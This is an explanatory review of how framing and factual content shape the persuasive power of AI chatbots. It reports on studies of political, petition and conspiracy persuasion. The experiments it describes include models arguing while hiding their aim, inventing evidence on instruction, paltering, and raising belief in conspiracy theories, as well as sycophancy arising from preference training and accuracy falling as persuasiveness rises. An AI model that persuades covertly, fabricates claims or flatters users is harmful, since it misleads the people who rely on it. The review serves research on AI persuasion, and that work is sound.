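# Narrative and emotional framing versus informational content in AI outputs

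## Framing and information: definitions and how studies separate them

Framing is the wording, order, emphasis, form and tone a speaker uses to present given facts. Informational content is the claims in a message that are relevant to the decision and that someone could check as true or false. Advice from a doctor, a leaflet or a chatbot always has both, and readers take them in together, so finding out which one influenced a decision requires a carefully designed experiment.

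In their review *The Psychology of Framing*, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) found no single good definition of "framing". Some researchers mean a structure in memory, such as what a person knows about children's birthday parties. Linguists often mean the background knowledge that a word calls up, and students of communication mean the form of the message itself, which is the sense that matters for AI advice. Flusberg and his co-authors also point out that no message is free of framing, because a speaker has to choose some wording. Even a table of plain figures is a form of presentation, so experiments in this area can only compare one presentation with another.

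A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict the next word or part of a word, and it writes an answer by repeating this prediction. Developers then usually apply preference training, in which human or AI raters compare answers and the developers adjust the model towards the ones the raters prefer. In the standard form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict the raters' choices, then tune the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters see facts and presentation in the same block of text, so their choices can reward either. One possible by-product is sycophancy, or agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

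### One treatment, four messages

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether to give a six-year-old a preventive treatment before the winter. The numbers are imaginary. Of 100 untreated children, 10 go to hospital with a lung infection. Of 100 treated children, 4 go to hospital with the infection and another 2 with an allergic reaction to the treatment. A chatbot could deliver those facts in at least four ways:

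- As plain figures: "Without treatment, 10 in 100 children go to hospital with the infection. With it, 4 in 100 do, and another 2 in 100 go to hospital with an allergic reaction."
- As a patient's story: "Maya's parents went back and forth. Two in 100 treated children end up in hospital with a reaction, and that scared them. But 10 in 100 untreated children end up there with the infection, against 4 in 100 treated ones. Maya had her treatment in October. She was at school all winter."
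- As a warning: "Do nothing, and your child runs a 10 in 100 risk of lying in a hospital bed this winter, struggling to breathe. Treatment cuts that to 4 in 100, with a 2 in 100 risk of a reaction that needs hospital care."
- As an appeal to being a good parent: "You're asking because you put your child first. Parents like you weigh 10 in 100 against 4 in 100, accept the 2 in 100 risk of a hospital stay from a reaction, and protect their kids."

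Maya's story is a narrative appeal, an attempt to persuade through characters, events and their consequences. The warning is an emotional appeal, an attempt to persuade by arousing a feeling such as guilt, hope or, in this case, fear. The last message is an identity appeal, which links the choice to the reader's group, values or self-image. It also shows some warmth, meaning language that signals friendliness, empathy and good intent.

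Smaller changes of wording also count as framing. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. Equivalence framing describes the same fact in logically equivalent ways, such as "4 in 100 treated children get the infection" or "96 in 100 stay free of it", or gives a rate per 10,000 people instead of per 100. Emphasis framing makes some true considerations more prominent than others. For example, a chatbot might open with the infection and mention the allergic reaction last, or do the reverse.

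Emphasis framing can become a change of content. A writer who drops the allergic reaction has removed a fact, and if every remaining sentence is true, the result is paltering, or misleading someone with true statements. Brugman co-wrote a review of political framing experiments, which found that about nine in ten of the frames were emphasis frames. Many "framing effects" in the older literature may therefore mix a change of presentation with a change in what people learned. Defenders of such studies reply that politicians and journalists rarely restrict themselves to logically equivalent wordings, so experiments on emphasis are closer to real life.

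Two further measures, information density and accuracy, concern only the facts in a message. Information density is the number of fact-checkable claims. The plain version above has three, and adding that 40 countries have approved the treatment would make it four, even if that claim were false. Accuracy is the share of checkable claims that are true, so adding a false claim can raise density while lowering accuracy. Philosophers reserve the word "manipulation" for influence that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning, in contrast to rational persuasion, which offers reasons the person can examine. A story or a warning may be either manipulation or rational persuasion.

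### Where framing enters the arithmetic

Bayes' rule gives the standard account of how evidence ought to move a belief. In its simplest form,

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{treatment works})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{treatment does nothing})}$$

A parent who has not yet seen the figures might think it equally likely that the treatment works as described or does nothing. A trial result that is three times as likely if the treatment works should move the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. Maya's healthy winter should move them far less, because 96 in 100 treated children escape the infection if the treatment works and 90 in 100 do if it does nothing. One healthy treated child therefore multiplies the odds by 0.96/0.90, or about 1.07, which raises the probability from 50% to just under 52%. If the writer went looking for a healthy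 treated child to write about, the story should not raise it at all, since such children exist whether or not the treatment works.

Nothing in the rule responds to tone or wording as such. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, add a place for them. They start from Bayesian persuasion, a standard model in economics with a sender who knows the state of the world (whether the treatment works, say) and a receiver who does not. The sender commits in advance to a signalling scheme π, a rule that gives the probability of each signal *s* in each state ω. To this they add a frame *c*, which the sender picks before learning the state, so that the frame cannot depend on the truth. A fixed mapping, which the sender cannot alter, turns the frame into the receiver's starting belief μ<sub>c</sub>. The signal then updates that belief by Bayes' rule:

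$$\mu_c(\omega \mid s) = \frac{\mu_c(\omega)\,\pi(s \mid \omega)}{\sum_{\omega'} \mu_c(\omega')\,\pi(s \mid \omega')}$$

In the treatment example, suppose that a reassuring opening raises the parent's starting belief from 50% to 60%. The same trial result then raises it to 82% instead of 75%. A parent who wants to be 80% sure before agreeing would therefore agree only after reading the reassuring opening, even though the evidence is identical and the parent updates correctly in both cases.

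Dütting and colleagues use a courtroom example to show that framing can change a decision by shifting a belief only slightly. A prosecutor gains 1 from a conviction and nothing from an acquittal, while the judge wants the just verdict. The prosecutor recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones. (The paper's prose swaps guilty and innocent, but its numbers fit only this version.) A judge who starts with a 33% belief in guilt reaches 49.6% on hearing "convict", and so always acquits. If the style of argument raises the starting belief by a third of a percentage point, to one third, the recommendation raises it to exactly 50%. The model breaks the tie in the prosecutor's favour, so the judge convicts about two defendants in three.

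They prove that such jumps occur for almost any payoffs when the signalling scheme is fixed and some signal can occur in every state. If the sender can redesign the signals along with the frame, the best achievable payoff instead changes smoothly with the starting belief. Experiments should measure both beliefs and choices, because a frame can shift beliefs slightly but change many choices, or shift beliefs without changing choices, depending on how many people are near their threshold.

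The four messages expose a gap in the model, which allows framing to change what the receiver believes but not how much the outcomes matter to them. Dütting and colleagues defend this with evidence that people play the same prisoner's dilemma differently when it is called the "Community Game" than when it is called the "Stock Market Game", apparently because the name changes what they expect the other player to do. But the image of a child struggling to breathe may make the infection seem worse without changing a parent's estimate of the risk. The good-parent message may make refusing less appealing because the parent would feel like a bad parent. Both effects would change the decision without changing what the parent believes about the treatment.

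No one has yet shown that it is easy to know which beliefs a frame produces. Researchers asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 what a fashion-minded shopper would believe about a clothing line after reading Patagonia's text for its outerwear, and asked 55 people a simpler version of the question. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the human ones, and Claude ranked the four possible product types in the same order as the people did. But both the models and the people were guessing what someone else would believe, so their agreement is weak evidence of what such shoppers would believe.

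### An experiment that isolates framing

To separate framing from information, researchers hold the facts fixed, randomly assign people to different presentations, and record what each person chooses and whether the choice was correct. Judging correctness requires a standard, which in the treatment example could be the parent's stated wish to keep the child out of hospital. Accepting treatment is then correct, because 6 in 100 treated children are hospitalized for one reason or the other, compared with 10 in 100 untreated children. The design also needs a second set of facts under which accepting is a mistake. If the allergic reaction sends 12 in 100 treated children to hospital, the total for treatment rises to 16 in 100 and the parent should refuse.

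Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, ran an experiment of this kind, although they tested language models as decision-makers, not people reading what models write. In one case, an applicant for a mortgage refinancing has a credit score of 672 and the minimum is 680, so the correct answer is to deny. One version of the case adds a vivid account of housing insecurity and danger. Another adds a neutral passage, such as one about a botanical garden, whose length is within 10% of the emotional one. A further version changes the score to 700, which should change the answer to approval. This version makes it possible to distinguish a system that is unaffected by emotional content from one that always denies.

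Across eight models, the emotional passages had almost no effect, with a Cohen's *h* (a measure of the gap between two proportions) of 0.003. Chun and Elkins compare this with a range of 0.3 to 0.8 for people, but that range comes from different experiments with different materials, so the hundredfold contrast is rough. The models passed 82.2% of the checks in which the evidence changed, which rules out simple rigidity. The original instructions declared the emotional passage inadmissible, but the effect stayed negligible when the researchers removed that instruction. A blunt order to approve the application regardless did reverse the decisions of seven of the eight models.

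With human readers, the same design has several confounds, and length is the easiest to see. Maya's story is about twice as long as the plain figures, and a longer text may persuade because it looks thorough. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) lists verbosity among the general-purpose tactics that human and machine persuaders may fall back on. Neutral padding evens out the length, but the added dull text may distract people from the figures.

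The perceived source is harder to hold constant. Plain figures sound as if they come from a hospital, while "parents like you" sounds as if it comes from a friend or a salesman. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues report in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the experimental work, that an AI label can weaken a political argument. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), people who recognise an attempt to persuade them may resist it or reinterpret the message. Researchers can name the same source on every version and then ask participants who they think wrote it. Without both steps, they can't tell whether a weak result for the good-parent message means that identity appeals fail or only that readers suspected a sales pitch.

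Critics of survey experiments often also worry that participants guess the purpose of the study and give the answers the researcher wants. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson replicated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants, told a randomly chosen group of them what the experimenter hoped to find, and saw no change in the treatment effects.

### Implied facts and information equivalence

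The hardest confound to remove is that changing the presentation tends to add new facts. A parent who reads that Maya "was at school all winter" may infer that side effects pass quickly. The parents in the story "went back and forth", which suggests that doubt is common. A reasonable person would therefore draw different conclusions from the four messages, even though all four give the same three figures.

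Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, gave this problem its general form. Let *Z* stand for the version of the text a person reads and *B* for that person's beliefs about background features of the situation, the ones the researcher did not intend to change. Two versions are information equivalent if

$$B_i(Z_i = 1) = B_i(Z_i = 0) \quad \text{for every person } i$$

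In one example from research on war, experimenters tell some people that a country developing nuclear weapons is "a democracy" and others that it is "not a democracy", then ask whether they would support an attack. But the label also changes where people imagine the country to be, so any difference in support might come from beliefs about geography. Randomisation does not help, because the randomly assigned label itself causes the difference in background beliefs. In one review of scenario-based survey experiments, only 14% showed any awareness of the problem.

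Implied facts are a problem when a researcher wants to measure the effect of one particular belief. They don't need to be removed when the question is how people respond to a text as written, as when a health service compares two leaflets, because they are part of what the text does. But the claim that Maya's story works *because it is a story* holds only if the story changes nothing else that affects the choice.

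Dafoe and colleagues recommend asking placebo questions, which are about things the manipulation should not affect, and checking whether the answers differ between groups. For the treatment, researchers could ask how common the infection is, or how long an allergic reaction lasts. Dafoe and colleagues also tested three ways of preventing the problem. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract did not work. Spelling out the background details helped, but only for those details and ones closely tied to them. Writing a chance event into the scenario, so that the feature of interest arises more or less at random, reduced the imbalance on all the background beliefs, though it raises other difficulties.

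Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, argue that two wordings of the same fact, such as "96 in 100 stay free of the infection" and "4 in 100 get it", can carry different information because speakers choose which one to use. Equivalence framing may therefore not fully separate framing from information. Suppose speakers say "A" more often when some background condition *C* holds than when it does not. If "A" and "B" are the only wordings available, speakers must say "B" less often when *C* holds. By Bayes' rule, hearing "A" then raises the probability of *C* and hearing "B" lowers it, so a listener who ignored the wording would be ignoring evidence about *C*.

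Speakers tend to mention what exceeds their expectations. In one experiment, participants rolled a die six times. Some dice had five black faces and one white, and others had the reverse. When the rolls came out three black and three white, 83% of participants reported the number of black rolls if black was the rare colour on their die, compared with 36% if it was the common one. Listeners pick up on this tendency. When asked for "a half-empty cup", participants handed over the cup that had started out full more often than when asked for a half-full one. In another experiment, participants described a research team to a supervisor. They were much more likely to quote the team's "success" rate if they had read that the team was brilliant than if they had read that it was incompetent, although the rate was identical.

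A parent who hears the infection rate among treated children, and doesn't know what is normal, has some reason to suspect that the rate is high. Likewise, the classic finding that patients accept a treatment more readily with "80% survival" than with "20% mortality" need not show a failure of reason. Sher and McKenzie do not apply this argument to every framing effect. In the best-known one, people choose between a programme that saves 200 of 600 lives for certain and a gamble with the same average outcome. Most take the sure option when the text counts lives saved and the gamble when it counts deaths. Asked to write their own descriptions, 81% of those who favoured the sure option put it in terms of lives saved, against 48% of those who favoured the gamble. The wording therefore leaks information about the writer's preference, but Sher and McKenzie call the evidence preliminary. In their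 encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*, they also leave open whether the argument covers goal framing, which urges an action by stressing either the benefits of acting or the drawbacks of not acting, and which includes the treatment warning.

*How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,593 people. The sentence "Girls are just as good as boys at math" asserts equality but makes boys the standard of comparison. In the first experiment, participants read a report that used either this wording or the same wording with the groups reversed, and then had to say which sex is naturally more skilled. Among those who did not name the comparison as an influence on their answer, 77% picked boys after the original wording and 35% after the reversed wording. People who scored higher on a separate test of reading implied meaning were more likely to pick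 whichever group the sentence treated as the standard, as the leakage account predicts but an account based on careless reading would not.

The same experiment shows the limit of the defence. The readers drew a natural inference from the wording, and it led them away from the report's finding that girls and boys perform equally well. An inference from a speaker's choice of words is only as reliable as the link between those words and the facts. That link is plausible for a doctor who says "mortality" because the rate is worrying. It is weaker for an advertiser, and for a chatbot it is an open empirical question, since its wording may reflect the text it learned from, the phrasing of the user's question or the preferences of raters. A version of the die experiment with language models as the speakers would test the link directly. To study the readers, researchers could adapt the chance event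 used by Dafoe and his co-authors and tell parents that a computer picked one of several wordings at random. Any remaining effect could not come from what the choice of wording reveals about the speaker.

### Attitudes, actions and worse decisions

Psychologists usually start with Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model to explain why presentation influences people beyond any information it implicitly conveys. On the central route, a person thinks through the arguments. On the peripheral route, the person relies on cues, such as the credibility of the source or a feeling the message arouses. Petty's slides, hosted by the National Cancer Institute (2020), show the two routes as ends of a continuum from low to high thinking. Where a person falls on it depends on motivation and ability, which in turn depend on factors such as personal relevance and prior knowledge. The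 peripheral route takes less effort and is the default. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) notes in its summary of the theory that attitudes formed on the central route tend to be more stable.

The central and peripheral routes correspond poorly to information and framing, because readers can process either one by either route. A parent can reason carefully about Maya's case, and a tired parent can take a block of statistics as a sign of expertise without examining any of them. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations, found that language models persuade mostly through logic, evidence and structured reasoning, while people lean more on emotion, social testimony and pressure to conform. These findings describe the text and leave open how readers process it.

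Studies also differ in what they count as success. Attitude change is a shift in how favourably or strongly a person evaluates something, and behaviour change is a shift in what the person does. A parent may come to favour the treatment but never book the appointment. Researchers usually report a persuasive effect, which is the average difference in opinion or behaviour between people who received a message and a control group. They usually give it in percentage points where the scale allows. Some studies measure only how convincing people found the text, a measure that Noels and colleagues class as a proxy.

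Researchers also need accuracy in its second sense, the share of people's decisions that are correct, because none of these measures shows whether people decided well. The imaginary results below show the difference. Half of the parents in each row read the facts under which treatment keeps more children out of hospital, and the other half read the facts under which it sends more children there.

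| Message | Accept when treatment helps | Accept when treatment harms | Accept overall | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain figures | 60% | 30% | 45% | 65% |
| Warning | 75% | 45% | 60% | 65% |
| Figures with a clear explanation | 75% | 15% | 45% | 80% |

Compared with the plain figures, the warning raises acceptance by 15 points but does not change the share of correct decisions, because it pushes parents towards the treatment whether it is helpful or harmful. The explanation does not change average acceptance but raises the share of correct decisions by 15 points. Had the warning pushed acceptance of the harmful treatment to 55%, correct decisions would have dropped to 60%. A study that included only the helpful treatment would have wrongly credited the warning with a 15-point gain in correct decisions.

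## Facts against stories and other strategies in AI conversations

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) directly compared facts with stories and other strategies for changing people's opinions. The study collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the United Kingdom, most of whom chatted with one of 19 language models. The models ranged from ones small enough to run on a laptop to large ones such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most capable available in May 2025.

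A computer assigned each participant one of 707 political positions, such as that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants rated the position from 0 to 100 on three questions, explained their view in writing, chatted with the model and then rated the position again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the position and not to reveal that aim. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Most of the control group chatted about something unrelated, such as cats or working from home. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

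### Eight instructions to the model

For each conversation, the researchers picked one of eight instructions at random. In the basic one, they told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. The information prompt called for new facts, studies and expert opinion, and for a logical case instead of emotional appeals. In the storytelling prompt, they told the model to open with a story about someone it had supposedly met online, add emotional detail and conflict, and work relevant facts into the narrative. Two other prompts used moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which starts with open questions and careful listening before making arguments. In the norms prompt, they told the model to stress that people similar to the listener already agreed. The debate prompt called for many kinds of argument and for rebuttals of objections. A combined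 prompt let the model choose among the strategies.

The table's middle column shows average results across all three studies in the paper. The last column shows the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation in the third study, which used only recent commercial models.

| Strategy | Persuasive effect relative to the basic prompt (points) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.29 | 21.8 |
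| Combined | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The information prompt moved opinion by 10.60 points and the basic prompt by 8.34, so asking for facts raised the effect by 27%. Storytelling came sixth of eight but still moved opinion by about 8.3 points, and the gaps between storytelling, norms and the basic prompt are far too small to be meaningful. Storytelling was 0.75 points above the basic prompt in one round of conversations and 0.80 below it in another, and the difference was never clearly distinguishable from zero. In the first round, which included many small models, the debate prompt did better than the information prompt.

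Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than giving the model no strategy. Deep canvassing fell 3.5 points behind the basic prompt in the third study, perhaps because seven turns leave little time for argument once the model has finished asking questions. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such methods may work less well when an AI uses them, for instance because people find it less empathic than a human. Stories written by a model may also be weaker than human ones. Across the studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, human-written messages were typically more vivid and personal.

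The models seem to have followed their instructions. GPT-4o graded 1,000 of the conversations, and the requested strategy got the highest average score under every prompt, though no human checked those grades. But the storytelling conversations also contained more checkable claims than the basic ones. The experiment therefore ranks eight instructions as the models of 2025 carried them out, and most of those instructions produced a mixture of facts and presentation.

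### Counting claims

Hackenburg and his co-authors attribute the ranking to information density. To measure it, they had GPT-4o extract the checkable claims from every message, which gave 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their average counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

The researchers then calculated the average number of claims and the average final opinion for each strategy *s* in each round of conversations *r*. They fitted a line through these averages, with a separate starting level for each round:

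$$\text{opinion}_{s,r} = \alpha_r + \beta \times \text{claims}_{s,r}$$

Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (slope β, 95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion across strategies was 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99. With only eight strategies to compare, the data fit anything from a very weak relationship to a nearly perfect one.

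These results don't prove that claims cause persuasion, because the researchers randomised the instruction and not the number of claims. The information prompt also asked the model to explain complex facts simply, use analogies, cite studies and correct misconceptions. Any of these could persuade people, and each would tend to increase the number of claims. The norms prompt fits the claim-count explanation poorly. In the third study it produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt, for which the slope predicts a gain of 2.3 points, but it was 0.9 points less persuasive. The information prompt added more than 17 claims in the same study, for which the slope predicts a gain of about 5 points, but the actual gain was 2.8.

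The slope also leaves most of the persuasive effect unexplained. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims and moved opinion by 9.4 points. At 0.30 points each, the claims account for about 1.7 of those points. This estimate is rough because it assumes the line stays straight down to zero claims, but much of the remainder probably comes from things fact-checkers don't count, such as arguments from principle or a good answer to a participant's particular worry. The format also matters, since a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people 3.6 points further than a single 200-word message from the same model, while tailoring the conversation to the individual added only 0.43 points.

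An experiment with a reward model supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the average effect of two open Llama models by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3. It also added 1.15 claims per conversation, but at the estimated slope those would account for only about a third of a point. The reward model was evidently selecting for something else that persuades people, which can't be identified from the claim counts.

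### Slowing the AI down

A later experiment came closer to changing the amount of information directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 competitive debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a major international tournament. The debaters chose the policy issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI, instructed to use information, still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

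Of the 56 debaters, 43 came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and reread their old conversations alongside what the AI would have written at each point. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, a change small enough to be due to chance.

In the same round, the researchers limited some of the AI conversations to human speed and length. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second. Under these limits, it averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds. It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned both dropped by about 12 points. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood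 dropped by about half as much.

This is better evidence for the role of information than the slope across eight prompts, because the model kept the same strategy but had less room to use it. But length, speed and the number of claims all changed together, and long replies that arrive instantly may give people less chance to think of objections. Hackenburg and his team found, however, that the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words was, which is evidence against length as the only explanation.

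The coached debaters were as persuasive as an AI that made about 12 claims per conversation. Coaching raised the debaters' own claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made between four and five, so something other than the number of claims seems to have made up the difference. The data do not support storytelling as the explanation. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or listening than on facts, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. However, the persuaders chose their own approach, so this comparison is weaker than a randomised one.

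### More claims, less accuracy

If a model persuades by making more claims, it matters whether the claims are true. In the 2025 study, a language model with web search rated each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. By this measure, 81% of claims were accurate. The ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The table shows how results changed in the third study when the researchers switched from the other seven prompts to the information prompt.

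| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

Every model became more persuasive and less accurate. Grok-3 made the most claims, and fewer than half of them were accurate under the information prompt. It still persuaded people less than GPT-4.5, which made 22 claims, so the number of claims alone does not explain the differences between models.

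Training for persuasion also reduced accuracy in some cases. The reward model made the Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive but lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Of the two versions of GPT-4o, which differed in the developer's later training, the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive and 12.5 points less accurate. But on the commercial models in the third study, the reward model added 0.80 points of persuasion with no clear change in accuracy. Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations made them 4.9 points more accurate and left their persuasiveness about the same.

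There are two plausible reasons why persuasion and inaccuracy rise together. False claims might be unusually persuasive, since a model can invent exactly the evidence it needs. Or a model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes may run out of ones it knows and start making mistakes, in which case the errors don't cause the persuasion.

To test whether fabrication makes AI more persuasive, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information in some conversations and compared them with conversations using the ordinary information prompt. The persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower with the instruction to fabricate, a difference that could be due to chance. But the instruction reduced the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 points, so the two groups read almost the same mixture of true and false claims. The result is therefore little evidence of how wholesale invention would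 affect persuasion.

A second analysis compared all the experimental conditions to test whether inaccurate claims predicted persuasion when the total number of claims was held constant. In the third study, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.31 points, but the gain was 0.30 points smaller if the claim was inaccurate. On these figures, a false claim added almost nothing, which favours the by-product explanation.

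The debater experiments suggest otherwise. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims explained 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Neither analysis is conclusive, because nobody randomly assigned people to hear true or false claims. The natural next experiment would do this while holding the number and subject of the claims fixed.

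### Evidence or the appearance of evidence

A long list of facts can be a very good reason to change one's mind. Suppose that each of 25 claims is 10% more likely to be true if a policy works than if it does not. If the claims are independent of each other, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the policy works by

$$1.1^{25} \approx 10.8$$

and someone who started at 50% should end up at 92%. People who moved a long way after a dense conversation may therefore have been reasoning well from what they heard.

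The calculation depends on the claims being true, independent and fairly chosen, but a model told to argue one side looks only for support, like the writer who went looking for a healthy treated child. On most political questions it will find 25 supporting facts for either side, so the facts are mainly evidence that the model is good at searching. A listener who knew this would discount them heavily, but the researchers had told the model to hide its aim, which deprived participants of the information they most needed to weigh its claims.

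Participants also could not make up for this by spotting errors. In the debater experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. In the 2025 study, that feeling had a 0.90 correlation with persuasion across strategies, at least as strong as the correlation for claim counts.

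People reason from a false statement they believe in the same way as from a true one, so even false claims could have persuaded people through their content. More claims could lead to more persuasion in at least three ways, and Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish them. Each claim may add a little weight. A larger number may raise the chance that a person hears the one argument that matters to them. Or people may take the number itself as a sign of a strong case, without weighing any of the claims. Only in the last case does the information persuade through presentation rather than content. An experimenter could test for this case by replacing half of a model's claims with true statements that have no bearing on the issue. If the model remained as persuasive, people would be responding to the number of claims.

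Some indirect evidence counts against the cue explanation. According to the elaboration likelihood model, opinions that people form without much thought should fade faster. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (14% retained), and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4 (5% retained). Both effects had nearly disappeared, but the AI's, which came from information-heavy conversations, had not faded any faster.

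Trust in the source also affects how persuasive its claims are. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1, which corrected an economic misconception they held. A short message beforehand, indicating that the model was biased against the participant's party, reduced the correction's effect by 28%. Discounting a biased source is reasonable, so this result is consistent with people weighing evidence. But an opponent could issue the same warning about an accurate chatbot to weaken its corrections.

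### Conversations without facts

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*), Lin and colleagues (2025) had models argue for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. When the researchers barred a model from using facts and evidence, it became much less persuasive. The team also had a chatbot argue about a ballot measure on legalising psychedelics, and support among sceptics rose by nearly fifteen points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

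The loss of persuasive power is hard to reconcile with the rough calculation above, in which the claims accounted for less than a fifth of the effect. One possible reason is that a ban on facts has effects besides reducing the number of claims. A voter who asks why a candidate's tax plan would work and gets no evidence may think the model is evasive. The ban also removes the examples that make an argument from principle convincing. The result shows that much of the effect depends on facts, but not that the effect grows steadily with each additional fact.

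The chatbots also framed the facts they presented. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a commentary from an American think tank, describes the most persuasive chatbots as calm and evidence-led, but also as acknowledging people's concerns and appealing to shared values. The facts may be less persuasive without that framing.

Conspiracy theories are a harder test than party politics because the claims are often plainly false. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and a chatbot answered those reasons with specific evidence. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. In follow-up work, the team varied the chatbot's instructions and found that it did little to reduce belief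 when it had to argue without facts and evidence.

These results seemed to show that persuading people with facts favours the truth. In January 2026, Costello and colleagues tested that directly in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. GPT-4o argued either for or against a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. But when the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became far less able to promote the conspiracies.

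Requiring accuracy therefore makes it harder for a model to argue for something false. It offers less protection on ordinary political questions, where a model can build a one-sided case entirely from true statements, a practice called paltering. Checking each claim separately would not catch this, because the problem is what the model leaves out.

### From opinions to actions

Nearly all of these results come from paid participants talking, mostly about politics, to a model instructed to persuade them. Participants in the 2025 study could leave after two turns without losing their fee, and most stayed longer, but few people would choose to spend nine minutes reading two dozen claims about transport policy outside a study. People who ask a chatbot for medical or financial advice have more at stake, want the information, and may check it with a professional, so the strategies may rank differently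 for them.

The ranking changes when researchers measure what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points on average. The researchers compared eight strategies, and the information prompt was among the best at changing attitudes towards the petition but the worst at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. A prompt that combined all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points, and one that helped people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2.

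Strategies that left people feeling they had learned more also tended to change their attitudes more (a correlation of 0.85), but they did not tend to increase signing more (−0.16). The first experiment showed the same pattern. This is probably because the two outcomes involved different people. Attitudes changed mainly among those who had not supported the cause, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who already did. People who already agree with a petition have little use for another fact about it and may only need a reason to sign today.

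Information still worked in these conversations, since even the weakest strategy produced a large increase in signatures. An experiment on charity donations gives another reason not to dismiss facts. The debater team had an AI compete with professional fundraisers for Save the Children and instructed it to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus, and those who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more than those who talked to the fundraisers. The information the AI was told to give concerned the effect of the person's own action rather than the merits of the cause. The petition experiment had no storytelling prompt, so it leaves open whether a story would have collected more signatures than a list of facts.

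## Wording, order and emphasis when the facts stay the same

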